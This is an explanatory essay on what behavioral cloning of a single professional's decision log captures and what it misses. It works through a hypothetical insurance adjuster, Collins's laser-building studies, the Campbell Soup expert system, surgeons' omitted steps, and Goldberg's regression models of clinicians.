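# What behavioral cloning of individual professionals captures and what it leaves out

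## What cloning a professional means and what a copy could contain

Behavioral cloning trains a program to act as a recorded person acted. A learning algorithm takes a log of the person's decisions and the circumstances of each one, and fits a rule that predicts the decision from the circumstances. Most textbook examples involve robots and vehicles, but offices have also become a source of data because the software professionals use already keeps records. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expertise capture in workplace AI* that a worker's repeated choices to accept or reject something reveal judgment, and that activity logs may expose procedures nobody spelled out. An employer who trains a copy on such records presumably wants the judgment, but it is harder to say what else the copy will pick up.

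Suppose an insurer wants a copy of one adjuster who has settled household claims for fifteen years. For each file, the claims software stores the kind of loss, the sum claimed, the documents and photographs, the customer's history, and her decision to pay in full, pay a reduced sum, or refer the file to an investigator. Everything stored about the file at the moment she decides is the *situation*, and her decision is the *action*. A *demonstration*, or trace, is a record of what she did and the situation in which she did it. In machine learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or the odds of each action, for every situation. The adjuster has such a policy, but nobody can inspect it. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, treats the expert as an oracle, meaning that an observer sees the expert's actions but not how the expert arrived at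 them.

Behavioral cloning fits a policy to the demonstrations by ordinary supervised learning, the same technique that trains a spam filter on labeled emails. The objective is short:

choose θ to maximize Σᵢ ln π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the situation in the i-th demonstration, aᵢ is the action the adjuster took, θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, and π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability the policy gives to her action in that situation. The sum runs over the whole log. Three files are enough to illustrate the formula for two candidate policies.

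| Claim | What she did | Candidate A: probability (log) | Candidate B: probability (log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst pipe, $1,800, receipts attached | Paid in full | 0.9 (−0.105) | 0.6 (−0.511) |
| Stolen bicycle, $900, no receipt | Paid a reduced sum | 0.7 (−0.357) | 0.3 (−1.204) |
| Kitchen fire, $14,000, cover two weeks old | Referred to investigator | 0.2 (−1.609) | 0.5 (−0.693) |

Candidate A totals −2.071 and candidate B −2.408, so A is the better copy so far, even though it does badly on the fire. Training then nudges θ to raise the total. A has the most to gain on the fire, where doubling its probability from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.693, while raising its probability on the burst pipe to 1 adds only 0.105. When the action is an amount of money, Santana's notes use the squared gap between the professional's figure and the copy's instead of the logarithm.

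*Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) shows what this procedure produces for the simplest possible copy, one that only counts past actions. If ten files look alike in every logged respect, and she paid eight in full and reduced two, the best-scoring probabilities are her own frequencies, 0.8 and 0.2. For a kind of file that never appears in the log, the counting copy gives every action equal probability. More elaborate models extrapolate from similar files instead, which may go well or badly after, say, the first flood in the district. A difference between the situations in the training data and those where the copy is used is called a *distribution shift*.

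*Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) states more generally that, given enough data, maximizing the sum amounts to minimizing the mismatch between the expert's odds and the copy's, averaged over the situations the expert visits. Neither formula includes a term for whether the customer deserved the money.

### Five things in one log

Judgment is the weighing of relevant facts that makes her worth copying. It would appear in the log as a stable pattern. She is more likely to make a referral if the fire came soon after the cover began and less likely if someone promptly called the fire brigade, and later events show that she was right. Part of this may be *tacit knowledge*, which a person uses but has not or cannot put into words. If asked why a file looked wrong, she might say only that it did. Cloning works from what she did, so it does not need her explanation.

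There is some evidence that experts' behavior reveals more of their expertise than their explanations do. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, records of how novice and expert tutors replied to children's mistakes in mathematics, and had it write out the experts' decision steps. Novices who trained with those steps closed more of the gap to the experts than novices who trained with a framework that researchers had drawn from interviews with expert tutors. By the team's own analysis, though, the model had picked up specifically how experts communicate a reply. The records also came from many tutors, so the result is more about the tacit knowledge of a trade than that of any one person.

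Random slips are departures from her own usual practice caused by fatigue, distraction or chance. For example, she might pay a bicycle claim in full late on Friday and reduce the payment on an identical one on Monday. The log then contains two nearly identical files with different actions and no explanation. But it would look the same if she had reduced the second payment because she heard the caller hesitate on the telephone and didn't record it. Some of what looks like noise in a professional's record will therefore be judgment based on information missing from the log.

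Whether the copy repeats her slips depends on how it uses the odds it assigns to each action. If it picks actions at random according to those odds, it makes her slips as often as she does. If it always picks the most likely action, it leaves out the slips she makes in two files out of ten, and this *clean-up effect* makes it more consistent than she is.

Systematic errors are mistakes she makes repeatedly in the same kind of situation. Say she believes that wet timber floors dry out by themselves and underpays every such claim. In the log this mistake looks just like judgment, because it is regular and follows from the facts of the file, so a copy learns it easily. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who co-wrote the book *Noise*, told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. Bias is the average error, and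 noise is the scatter around it. If she underpays floors by $300 on average, with a random scatter of $400, her typical (root-mean-square) error is $500. A copy that drops the scatter and keeps the bias still underpays floors by the same average amount, but its typical error is only $300, which makes it much more accurate than she is.

Working shortcuts are her own ways of saving time, good or bad. For example, she might pay any claim under $500 without opening the photographs. In the log, her decisions below $500 would then not vary with what the photographs contain. This shortcut could well be sensible, because an hour of scrutiny costs more than it saves on a $200 claim, but it could also invite fraud.

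Machine-learning writers use the word "shortcut" for something different from the adjuster's $500 rule. Suppose the claims software adds a second reviewer's code to the file as soon as she starts a referral, a moment before the log captures her decision. A copy can then predict referrals almost perfectly from the code. The code is a *spurious cue*, meaning that the learner relies on it even though it only accompanies her action in the data and did not cause it. Researchers call this mistake *causal confusion*. The adjuster herself uses the $500 rule, whereas only the copy relies on the code. A new file has no code yet, so the copy can't use it to predict whether she would refer the claim.

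Her goals are not recorded. She may want to pay what each contract owes, or she may want to keep files from coming back to her desk, and on most claims both goals lead to the same decision. A *reward function* expresses a goal as a numerical score for how good each situation or action is. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers from demonstrations the reward function that the person seems to be pursuing. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes the usual approach as learning how an expert solves a task and the inverse approach as learning why. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the inverse problem ill-posed because several reward functions can make the same behavior optimal.

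### Four tests

An employer cannot separate these contents by reading the log more closely, because a consistent error and a sound judgment can produce identical rows. To tell them apart, the employer has to do something further with the copy.

The usual test of a copy is how often it agrees with the professional on new cases. The insurer holds back a few hundred of the adjuster's files, runs the copy on them and counts the matches. A copy that only memorized the old files, including her mistakes, does poorly. The match rate means little without a measure of how often the adjuster agrees with herself when she is given the same files again. Researchers who study *digital twins*, AI systems meant to answer or act as a named individual would, routinely correct for this. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites twins of 2,058 American survey respondents whose accuracy was about 0.72, or 0.88 as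 a share of the respondents' own consistency on a retest.

That share is a useful benchmark, but a copy can exceed it. If her eight-to-two split on the ten look-alike files is pure chance, she will agree with her own earlier decision 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a copy that always pays in full will agree with her 80% of the time. High agreement also doesn't show that the decisions are good, because a copy that underpays timber floors as she does will agree with her closely.

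Comparing both with true outcomes deals with that. Repair invoices, court rulings and investigators' findings show what a claim was worth, and the insurer can score the adjuster and the copy against them separately. If both err in the same direction on the same kind of claim, the copy has inherited a systematic error. Occasional errors that she makes and the copy doesn't are probably slips. But investigators report only on the files she referred, so the insurer won't know how many of the claims she paid were fraudulent until it audits a random sample of them.

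A tester can find shortcuts and spurious cues by changing one thing in the situation and comparing how the professional and the copy respond. If the tester swaps the photographs on a $400 claim, the professional still pays it because she never opens them, and a faithful copy pays it too. If the tester removes the reviewer's code, she keeps referring claims as before, but a copy that relied on the code refers far fewer.

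Identifying her goals takes a bigger change, one that alters what her actions lead to. Suppose the insurer starts sending reopened files to another team. An adjuster who wants to pay what is owed carries on as before, but one who wants a clear desk can now cut payments without the files coming back to her. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) treats this problem mathematically. An inferred reward can in principle carry over to new conditions, while a cloned policy stays tied to the conditions it was trained in. Demonstrations from one fixed set of conditions leave the reward ambiguous, but earlier theory that the paper builds on shows that two sufficiently different sets can be enough to resolve it. The paper's algorithm picks the conditions under which to watch the expert next, and in experiments it needed up to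 five times fewer demonstrations than rival methods.

The guarantee depends on the expert acting optimally for her goal, apart from a known amount of randomness. Any shortfall adds a proportional error to the result. This is a serious limitation for real professionals, because an adjuster who is wrong about floors could appear in the analysis to like underpaying for them.

None of this shows that the copy captures her in particular. To test that, the insurer needs to compare it with a model of the average professional. If her colleagues would decide 88 of 100 files as she does, a generic adjuster would agree with her on 88% of files, and nearly all the evidence of what is individual to her would be in the other 12. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for ordinary survey respondents, with twins built from each person's answers to more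 than 500 questions. Accuracy here is one minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale. The full twins scored 0.748, twins given only demographic facts such as age and income scored 0.746, a language model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

The 500 answers barely improved the twins' accuracy. Peng and colleagues also measured how well the twins ranked people on each question. The full twins reached an average correlation of 0.197, against 0.145 with demographics alone and 0.080 with no personal data, so they did capture a little about the individual that the accuracy score didn't reflect. These were consumers answering surveys, and a copy trained on thousands of an adjuster's decisions might do far better, but its accuracy alone still wouldn't show how much it had captured about that adjuster.

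Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) reported a related result in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, in which language models read people's social-media posts and then filled in a personality questionnaire on their behalf. The models did better on people near the middle of each trait and often gave central answers for people at the extremes. Average error would have hidden this difference, so the adjuster's copy needs separate scoring on the files where she and her colleagues disagree.

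### One person's record and everybody's

An insurer could avoid the question of individuality by pooling the logs of all its adjusters. The pooled model would have far more training data than a copy of one adjuster. *Train After You Measure* (Lucca, 2026) shows how little data one person's record can contain. Lucca trained models on between 50 and 587 labels made by a single email user. The training set held only seven commercial offers and eight spam messages, and a simple statistical classifier (logistic regression on word counts) never predicted either class. Fine-tuned language models caught spam in some runs and missed it in others.

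With all 587 labels, the simple classifier sorted messages by type with 73.3% accuracy, compared with 74.1% and 76.7% for the two language models. The test was so small that one email changed the score by 0.74 points. The simple classifier did better than the language models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a message needed a reply. One inbox is weak evidence about professionals in general. Still, firms often value experts for the rare cases, and if an adjuster sees eight suspicious fires in a year, a copy trained on that year has only eight examples to learn from.

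In exchange, one person's data have a consistent style. If half the adjusters pay doubtful claims in full and the other half pay nothing, a model that minimizes squared error on the pooled log will pay 50%, which no adjuster does. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a review of *Noise*, reports that when two of the book's authors audited an insurance company, its adjusters' payouts on identical claims differed by a median of 43%. The book divides this variability into *level noise* (some adjusters are more generous overall), *pattern noise* (individuals react differently to particular cases) and *occasion noise* (the same person varies from day to day). Only occasion noise corresponds to random slips. An adjuster's general severity and her reactions to particular cases are lasting, and a clone of her should reproduce them.

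Pooling several people's judgments tends to cancel their individual errors. In an interview on the blog Conversable Economist, *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman said he would expect averaging twelve underwriters' assessments of one risk to eliminate the noise and leave the bias. Similarly, in a model trained on twelve adjusters, the files of colleagues who know how timber behaves would dilute her mistake about floors, but a belief shared by the whole department would survive. A copy trained on her files alone lacks that correction, and more of her files would only reinforce the mistake. However, pooling would also dilute whatever she does better than the other eleven.

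## Laser builders and a soup-plant engineer: skill that experts could not put into words

Before companies could log an expert's decisions, anyone who wanted to copy an expert needed the expert to explain them, either in writing or in an interview. Cloning skips the explanation, which is an advantage only if explanations leave out something important that a log contains.

The sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how physicists learned to build a new kind of laser. In early 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory, which he calls Origin, announced a carbon dioxide laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had exceeded about half an atmosphere, because at higher pressures the electric discharge that energizes the gas tends to collapse into an arc. Origin used pulses too short for an arc to form, and sent them across the laser's axis to keep the voltage manageable.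 TEA stands for "transversely excited atmospheric."

By the summer of 1971 seven British laboratories had built such a laser or were trying to. Collins interviewed people at all of them, and later at the North American laboratories that had passed the technique on. The laser suited his purpose because anyone could tell whether a laboratory had acquired the skill by whether its laser worked. It was also fairly cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

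Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, although several had tried. An Origin scientist told him that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. The laboratories that succeeded had telephoned, visited or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Four of the twelve transfers of knowledge that Collins mapped involved somebody moving for a long stay. A visit often led to a failed attempt, then to more visits and calls. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from a go-between who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

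Some of this was secrecy. The universities saw each other as competitors, and several scientists admitted to answering visitors' questions truthfully without volunteering anything. But the builders also didn't know which details mattered. One scientist at Origin noticed that another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer (its opposition to sudden changes in current). People at the time thought this inductance was insignificant, and he said only his previous experience had let him see its role.

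Collins gave another example in a Physics Today *Q&A*. Even a correct circuit diagram doesn't show how long a wire should be, so someone working from one would naturally stand the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode was then too long, and its inductance too high, for the laser to work. Someone who had visited a working laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

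Explanations could also imply that more precision was needed than really was. For one design, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found the job impossible. Another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked. By Collins's estimate, cooperation between the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 on this point alone.

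Collins acknowledges that he chose a case that favored his argument. The field was new and experimental, so the physicists had learned little of the relevant craft as students. The lasers were also unreliable, and one respondent said that big ones worked perhaps one day in five, so missing knowledge may not explain every failure. But Collins describes a similar pattern in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). He reports that Western laboratories took some twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire, and attributes at least part of the delay to know-how that had not reached them.

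### Three reasons for not telling

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." His example was a familiar face, which people can pick out of a thousand without being able to say how. His earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), describes how a cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers toward that side, along a curve that depends on the lean and the speed. Physicists can write the rule down, but most cyclists have never heard of it, and reading it wouldn't keep a beginner upright.

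Collins later decided that the term "tacit knowledge" covered several different obstacles. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he calls knowledge *relational* when people could state it but don't, because they are keeping a secret, don't realize the listener needs it, or haven't noticed that it matters. The length of the capacitor's wire is an example. *Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the body. The standard example is balancing on a bicycle, which a person can learn only by practice, although a machine might follow the physicist's rule directly.

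*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society. A cyclist in traffic has to judge whether a driver's glance means "go ahead," and the answer differs between cities. Taber (2013) writes in a review of the book that Collins regards individuals as parasites feeding on knowledge located in society, and that the craft laboratories can pass on only by exchanging staff also counts as collective. That may be true of a physicist's general feel for apparatus, but the wire and the banister rail look relational, since somebody who knows to mention them can explain each in one sentence.

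### Campbell Soup's 151 rules

Aldo Cimino, the Campbell Soup Company's expert on the giant cookers that sterilize soup in the can, was retiring after 44 years. The company had no replacement for him, and if nobody diagnosed a faulty cooker quickly, the soup had to be thrown out (Jain, 1987, *Expert Systems*, a report for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization). In 1985 Campbell, with help from Texas Instruments, put his knowledge into an *expert system*, a program that gives advice by applying rules taken from a human specialist. The company reportedly chose this over training apprentices (Oravec, *Canning Knowledge*).

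Knowledge engineers, a new occupation at the time, wrote the rules for such programs by questioning the expert and restating the answers in the form "if this is the case, then that is true." Cimino's knowledge came to 151 rules. Texas Instruments' general-purpose software, Personal Consultant, applied them on one of the company's desktop computers.

One of the rules appears in the Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems*, the text of an exhibit from the mid-1980s. The rule applies when the cooker's temperature is wrong, the problem is at the intermediate cooling spray, the air signals into and out of the temperature controller are correct, and the valve is not open. In that case the valve is at fault, and the program tells the user to check the instrumentation and the air signal.

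The program used *backward chaining*, which means that it started from a possible conclusion and looked for the facts that would establish it. To test whether the valve was to blame, it would go through the four conditions and ask the user for any fact it lacked. If one condition failed, it would drop that conclusion and try another. (Oravec describes the program as judging how long to cook the soup, but the sample rule and Jain's account both concern finding faults.)

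Cimino could evidently put this part of his expertise into words. The rule is a short deduction that if the controller is sending the right signal and the valve stays shut, the valve is suspect. He also had an easier subject than the laser builders. A soup cooker has named parts that do known jobs, whereas one of the physicists told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how his laser worked.

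The rule leaves observation to the user, who has to notice that the temperature is off, trace it to the cooling spray and see that the valve is shut. Even if Cimino could tell a sticking valve by its sound, the program contained only the question of whether the valve was open. According to Jain, expert systems in general captured rules of thumb for fairly routine problems but had no intuition and could not learn, and the commercial ones assisted experts without replacing them.

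The museum's description gives no success rate for the program, and Oravec puts the word "successful" in quotation marks. The number of rules, 151, also doesn't show what share of Cimino's knowledge the engineers obtained. To measure that, they would have needed an independent list of what he knew.

### Measuring what experts omit

Psychologists had already given interviewers a reason to doubt people's explanations of their own choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by working out a plausible reason, as an outsider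 might.

If experts do the same, an interviewer may record a rule that the expert states confidently but doesn't follow. A log of the shoppers' choices that included each pair's position would have revealed the pattern. However, experts usually have good reasons for their choices, which the shoppers lacked because the stockings were identical.

Medical educators have come closer to measuring what experts omit, using *cognitive task analysis*, a family of structured interviews about the decisions behind a skilled performance. For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons at the University of Southern California who were known as outstanding teachers. Each surgeon performed a colonoscopy in front of a junior doctor while thinking aloud and describing every step and decision as thoroughly as possible. Each then described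 the procedure again from memory. Finally, an investigator who had reviewed the tapes asked them what they had been thinking.

The team used these interviews to compile a checklist of 26 steps and 16 decision points, then counted how many each surgeon had mentioned while teaching.

| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps explained (how to do them) | Decision points described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
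| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Even the most thorough surgeon left out more than half of the decisions. The list included how hard the surgeon can push the instrument without causing harm, which a beginner would badly want to know.

These percentages could be too high or too low as measures of what the surgeons couldn't say. The list includes obtaining the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works, which a surgeon may not mention because they are obvious. But the team built the list from what the same three surgeons said under questioning, so it omits anything that none of them could put into words even then. The surgeons may therefore have left out more than the table suggests. The team also had only one analyst and found no accepted standard list to check against.

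A later study from the same university, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), addressed part of this problem using the cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening of the airway through the front of the neck. Three experts taught the procedure on film, and three other surgeons helped supply the standard list of actions and decisions. The experts omitted on average 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions, though the list had only five decisions. They explained how to perform an action just 13% of the time.

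In the interviews that followed, the experts described 44% of the listed steps unprompted and 66% with prompting, so even skilled questioning left about a third of the steps unmentioned. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* compared methods for describing how to insert a shunt into the femoral artery, and likewise found that structured interviews produced descriptions about 70% more complete than unaided ones.

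That missing third is ambiguous for anyone copying a single expert, because a surgeon who never mentions a step may perform it without thinking or may not perform it at all. The checklist describes good practice among several surgeons, and the interviews record what each one says, so only watching a surgeon work would show which steps that surgeon performs.

### Would a recording have held it?

Recording experts at work does not solve the problem by itself, though researchers tried it in place of interviews with the pilots in the next section. Sullivan and colleagues had each procedure on video and still needed to question the surgeons, partly because video doesn't show a decision not to act. For example, surgeons had to decide whether to give glucagon, a drug that relaxes the bowel. When a surgeon considers it and decides against it, the video looks the same as if the surgeon had never thought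 of it.

A policy can be cloned without the list of decisions if the data include enough cases in which the surgeon gave the drug, enough in which she didn't, and whatever she noticed each time. People do want the list for teaching, and researchers have combined video with interviews to produce it. *Dissecting cardiac surgery* used video clips to prompt nine specialists in interviews about coronary bypass operations, and identified 137 distinct mental processes, 33 of them decision points.

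Interviews also cover cases that haven't happened. If a valve fails once in ten years, a knowledge engineer could have asked Cimino about it at any time, but a recorder would have captured his response only if it was running when the valve failed.

How much a recording can capture also depends on why the knowledge is tacit. It can capture relational knowledge if the equipment happens to pick up the relevant detail. A photograph of a working laser would have shown the capacitor up on its frame, but a log of voltages and gas pressures would not. A recording can also capture some of what people keep secret, because they reveal things in their work that they wouldn't volunteer to a visitor. Messages to colleagues reveal less, since they contain only what the sender thought worth saying, and a file about a person compiled from such messages has the same gap.

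But recording a detail doesn't show that it matters. One British group built a copy of a working laser that was exact as far as its members could see, but it failed and they gave up. A program that copied the laboratory that machined its electrodes to match the equations would instead reproduce precision that nobody needed. To learn that electrodes made from banister rail work just as well, the program would need records from several builders who did the job differently, including whose lasers worked.

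Recording has its clearest advantage over the interview in capturing somatic knowledge. A program that receives the lean, the speed and the angle of the handlebars many times a second doesn't need the cyclist to describe how to balance. But it is hard to record what the body senses. A surgeon judges how hard to push partly by feel, and a camera doesn't record resistance. Unless a force sensor on the instrument added the resistance to the log, her response to it would look like noise, as the adjuster's judgment did when she reacted to a caller's hesitation without recording it.

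Collective knowledge is harder, and an argument Collins made in 1974 applies to it. He considered the symbol *x* in algebra. It means the same thing in chalk or ink and on any day of the week, but it can stand for different quantities in different equations, and a capital *X* sometimes means something else. Anyone who tries to write down all these conventions ends up with something like a list of every past use of *x*. He thought such a list could not guide anyone's future use of the symbol.

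A log of demonstrations is a list of exactly this kind, but cloning can still capture a convention from examples, so his claim is too strong. Language models learned to use *x* from examples, and they use it correctly in equations they have never seen. But they learned it from the writing of a great many people, while one professional's log contains only the conventions that came up in her own cases, as they stood at the time.

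The insurance adjuster from the previous section treats a missing receipt as slightly suspicious because, in her district, people who buy an expensive bicycle keep the receipt. If most of her customers start buying secondhand through a phone app, a missing receipt will no longer be much reason for suspicion. She will learn this from neighbors and colleagues, perhaps without noticing that her standards have changed. A copy of her fitted to last year's files will keep counting missing receipts against those customers until somebody records her again.

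## Clinical psychologists and the equations fitted to their judgments

Long before the term "behavioral cloning" existed, psychologists were copying individual professionals from their recorded decisions. They asked a clinician or an admissions officer to judge a set of cases, fitted an equation to the judgments, and let the equation judge further cases in that person's place. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, traces the idea to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, who wanted to work out how judges of corn made up their minds. Psychologists call the practice *bootstrapping*, since the judges seem to improve on themselves without outside help. (Statisticians use the same word for an unrelated way of resampling data.)

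An insurer would have to wait for invoices and audits to score its adjuster and her copy against the truth. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, already had diagnoses that could stand in for the truth. He reanalyzed data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had gathered on 861 psychiatric patients at seven American hospitals and clinics. Each patient had been diagnosed with either psychosis, which involves a loss of contact with reality, or neurosis, a label that then covered anxiety and similar complaints. Each had also taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that produces 11 scores. Most of the scores measure how closely someone's answers resemble those of patients with a particular disorder.

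Meehl had hired 29 clinical psychologists of varying experience. They saw only the 11 scores and rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Meehl chose this problem because clinicians believed that the pattern across the scores mattered. If it did, simply adding up the scores should work badly.

For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression, a weighted sum of the 11 scores with the weights chosen to match that psychologist's own ratings as closely as possible. This is a very simple form of behavioral cloning, in which the scores are the situation, the rating is the action and the weights are the policy's adjustable numbers. Goldberg used the diagnoses only after the fitting, to measure *validity*, the correlation between a set of ratings and the diagnoses, for the psychologists and their models.

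| | Psychologists' ratings | Models of the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Typical (mean of 29) | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Composite (all 29 psychologists' ratings averaged) | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |

A regression fitted directly to the diagnoses, which gives the best possible weights for these patients, reached 0.46. None of these figures is high. With an accuracy of 0.28, the typical psychologist rated psychotic patients only about 0.56 standard deviations above neurotic patients, and the typical model increased that gap to 0.62. But for 25 of the 29 psychologists, the model was more accurate than the psychologist, and the other four models were behind by 0.01 at most. The best model was fitted to the ratings of the third most accurate psychologist, whose own accuracy was only 0.36.

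### Where the model's advantage comes from

The *lens model equation* explains this result. It takes its name from the psychologist Egon Brunswik's picture of a person who sees the truth only through a set of cues, as if through a lens. The cues here are the 11 scores. One weighted sum of them approximates the diagnosis and another approximates the psychologist's rating, and each approximation leaves a remainder:

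diagnosis = best weighted sum + remainder

rating = psychologist's weighted sum + remainder

Four correlations describe how these parts are related.

| Symbol | What it measures | Typical psychologist | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rₑ | How well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnosis | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Rₛ | How well the psychologist's weighted sum predicts the ratings | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| G | How closely the two weighted sums agree | 0.68 | 0.72 |
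| C | How closely the two remainders agree | 0.08 | 0.13 |

If the diagnosis and the rating are both rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is the average of their product. Multiplying the two lines above gives four products. A regression's remainder has no correlation with any of the cues, or with any weighted sum of them, so the two products that pair a weighted sum with a remainder average zero. That leaves the product of the two weighted sums and the product of the two remainders. The weighted sums have standard deviations Rₑ and Rₛ, and the remainders have standard deviations √(1 − Rₑ²) and √(1 − Rₛ²). Therefore:

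psychologist's validity = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

For the typical psychologist, the first term is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.241, and the second is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.046. They add up to 0.287. The measured figure, 0.28, differs slightly because Goldberg averaged each quantity over 29 people and rounded it.

The model follows its own weighted sum exactly and has no remainder. Rₛ becomes 1, the second term disappears, and what is left is G·Rₑ, or 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.313. The model therefore beats the person whenever

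G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) > C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

The model gains 0.072 through consistency (the left side) and loses 0.046 by discarding anything true in the psychologist's remainder (the right side), a net gain of about 0.03.

The model does not correct a psychologist's wrong weights, because a psychologist who pays too much attention to one scale does so for every patient. If the typical psychologist's weights had been right, G would have been 1 and the model would have reached 0.46 instead of 0.31. Wrong weights therefore lowered the result by about 0.15, five times what the model recovered. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), which models bootstrapping mathematically, likewise treats it as removing a judge's momentary noise and leaving personal bias in place.

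However, the model leaves out more than the psychologists' slips. The weighted sum accounts for 59% of the variation in the typical psychologist's ratings (0.77²). Fatigue and distraction probably explain much of the other 41%, but some of it could come from consistent responses to patterns in the scores that a weighted sum can't capture. If the remainder were pure chance, C would be close to zero. It was slightly positive, which suggests that the psychologists used some valid information that was missing from their models.

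The diagnoses are an imperfect standard too. *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making* (Ganzach, 1998), a later analysis of the same patients, notes that the hospital staff had the MMPI results when they diagnosed 469 of them. For these patients, the "truth" may partly be another clinician's reading of the same test. The staff had not seen the results for 300 patients from three of the seven samples. The typical model beat the typical psychologist in two of those three samples but lost in the largest, by 0.13 to 0.20.

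### Averaging, and new patients

Modeling did not improve the composite of all 29 psychologists, which scored 0.35 against 0.33 for its model. Averaging had already canceled most of the psychologists' lapses, as Kahneman expected it to do for underwriters, and Rₛ rose from 0.77 to 0.89. Averaging also preserved the psychologists' correct insights into the patterns, because they partly shared them, and C rose from 0.08 to 0.13. Replacing the composite with its model would add only 0.036 to the score through greater consistency and subtract 0.052 by leaving out real knowledge. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) gives a related condition for language models, which can outperform the noisy experts they learn from if the experts' errors are uncorrelated.

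The composite also beat the typical individual model, 0.35 to 0.31, so an employer who cares only about accuracy would do better to ask several people than to copy one. But using the composite requires all 29 psychologists to rate every patient. Goldberg suggested modeling the composite when clinicians' time is scarce, because that model still beat the typical psychologist.

Goldberg also tested the models on new patients, fitting each model to a fraction of the cases and comparing it with its psychologist on the rest. When fitted to half the patients, the model did better than the psychologist in 86% of the comparisons. This fell to 79% with a seventh of the patients (123) and 72% with a tenth (86). The models' average advantage fell only from 0.03 to 0.02.

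He repeated the exercise with the 200 patients from the clinic where the psychologists had done best. When fitted to all 200, all 29 models beat their psychologists. When fitted to just 33 patients, very few for estimating 11 weights, the models still won 62% of the comparisons on the other patients. A crude copy of one professional can apparently be built from a short record of judgments if the policy is simple enough.

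### Did the model need the psychologist?

A model of a psychologist might outperform her because it contains her expertise without her lapses. It might also do so merely because adding up sensible cues works well with almost any weights. To distinguish between these explanations, Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan built models that didn't use the psychologists' ratings. They decided in advance whether each score pointed toward or away from psychosis, put the scores on a common scale, and drew the sizes of the weights at random 10,000 times. They also tried equal weights.

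Dawes reports that on Goldberg's patients, random weights had an average validity of 0.30 and equal weights reached 0.34. The models of the psychologists averaged 0.31. The validity of any weighted sum of these scores is 0.46 times G, its agreement with the best weighted sum, so G was about 0.74 for equal weights, 0.68 for the typical psychologist's weights and 0.65 for random weights. On average, then, the psychologists' weights were barely better than random weights whose signs had already been chosen.

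Other data gave the same picture or a worse one. When students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades, models of their judgments reached 0.50 on average and equal weights reached 0.60. In a study of graduate admissions at the University of Oregon, the model of the committee's judgments reached 0.25, random weights 0.39 and equal weights 0.48. The copy was more accurate than the committee, at 0.19, and much less accurate than a formula that had never seen the committee's decisions. (Only 23 students' records were usable for the committee's own figure.)

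Weights often matter little because the cues overlap. The sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80 even when X and Y are unrelated, and at 0.93 when X and Y correlate at 0.5. Dawes concludes that experts contribute mainly by knowing which variables to look at and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. He cites a study in which doctors coded features of biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did predict survival.

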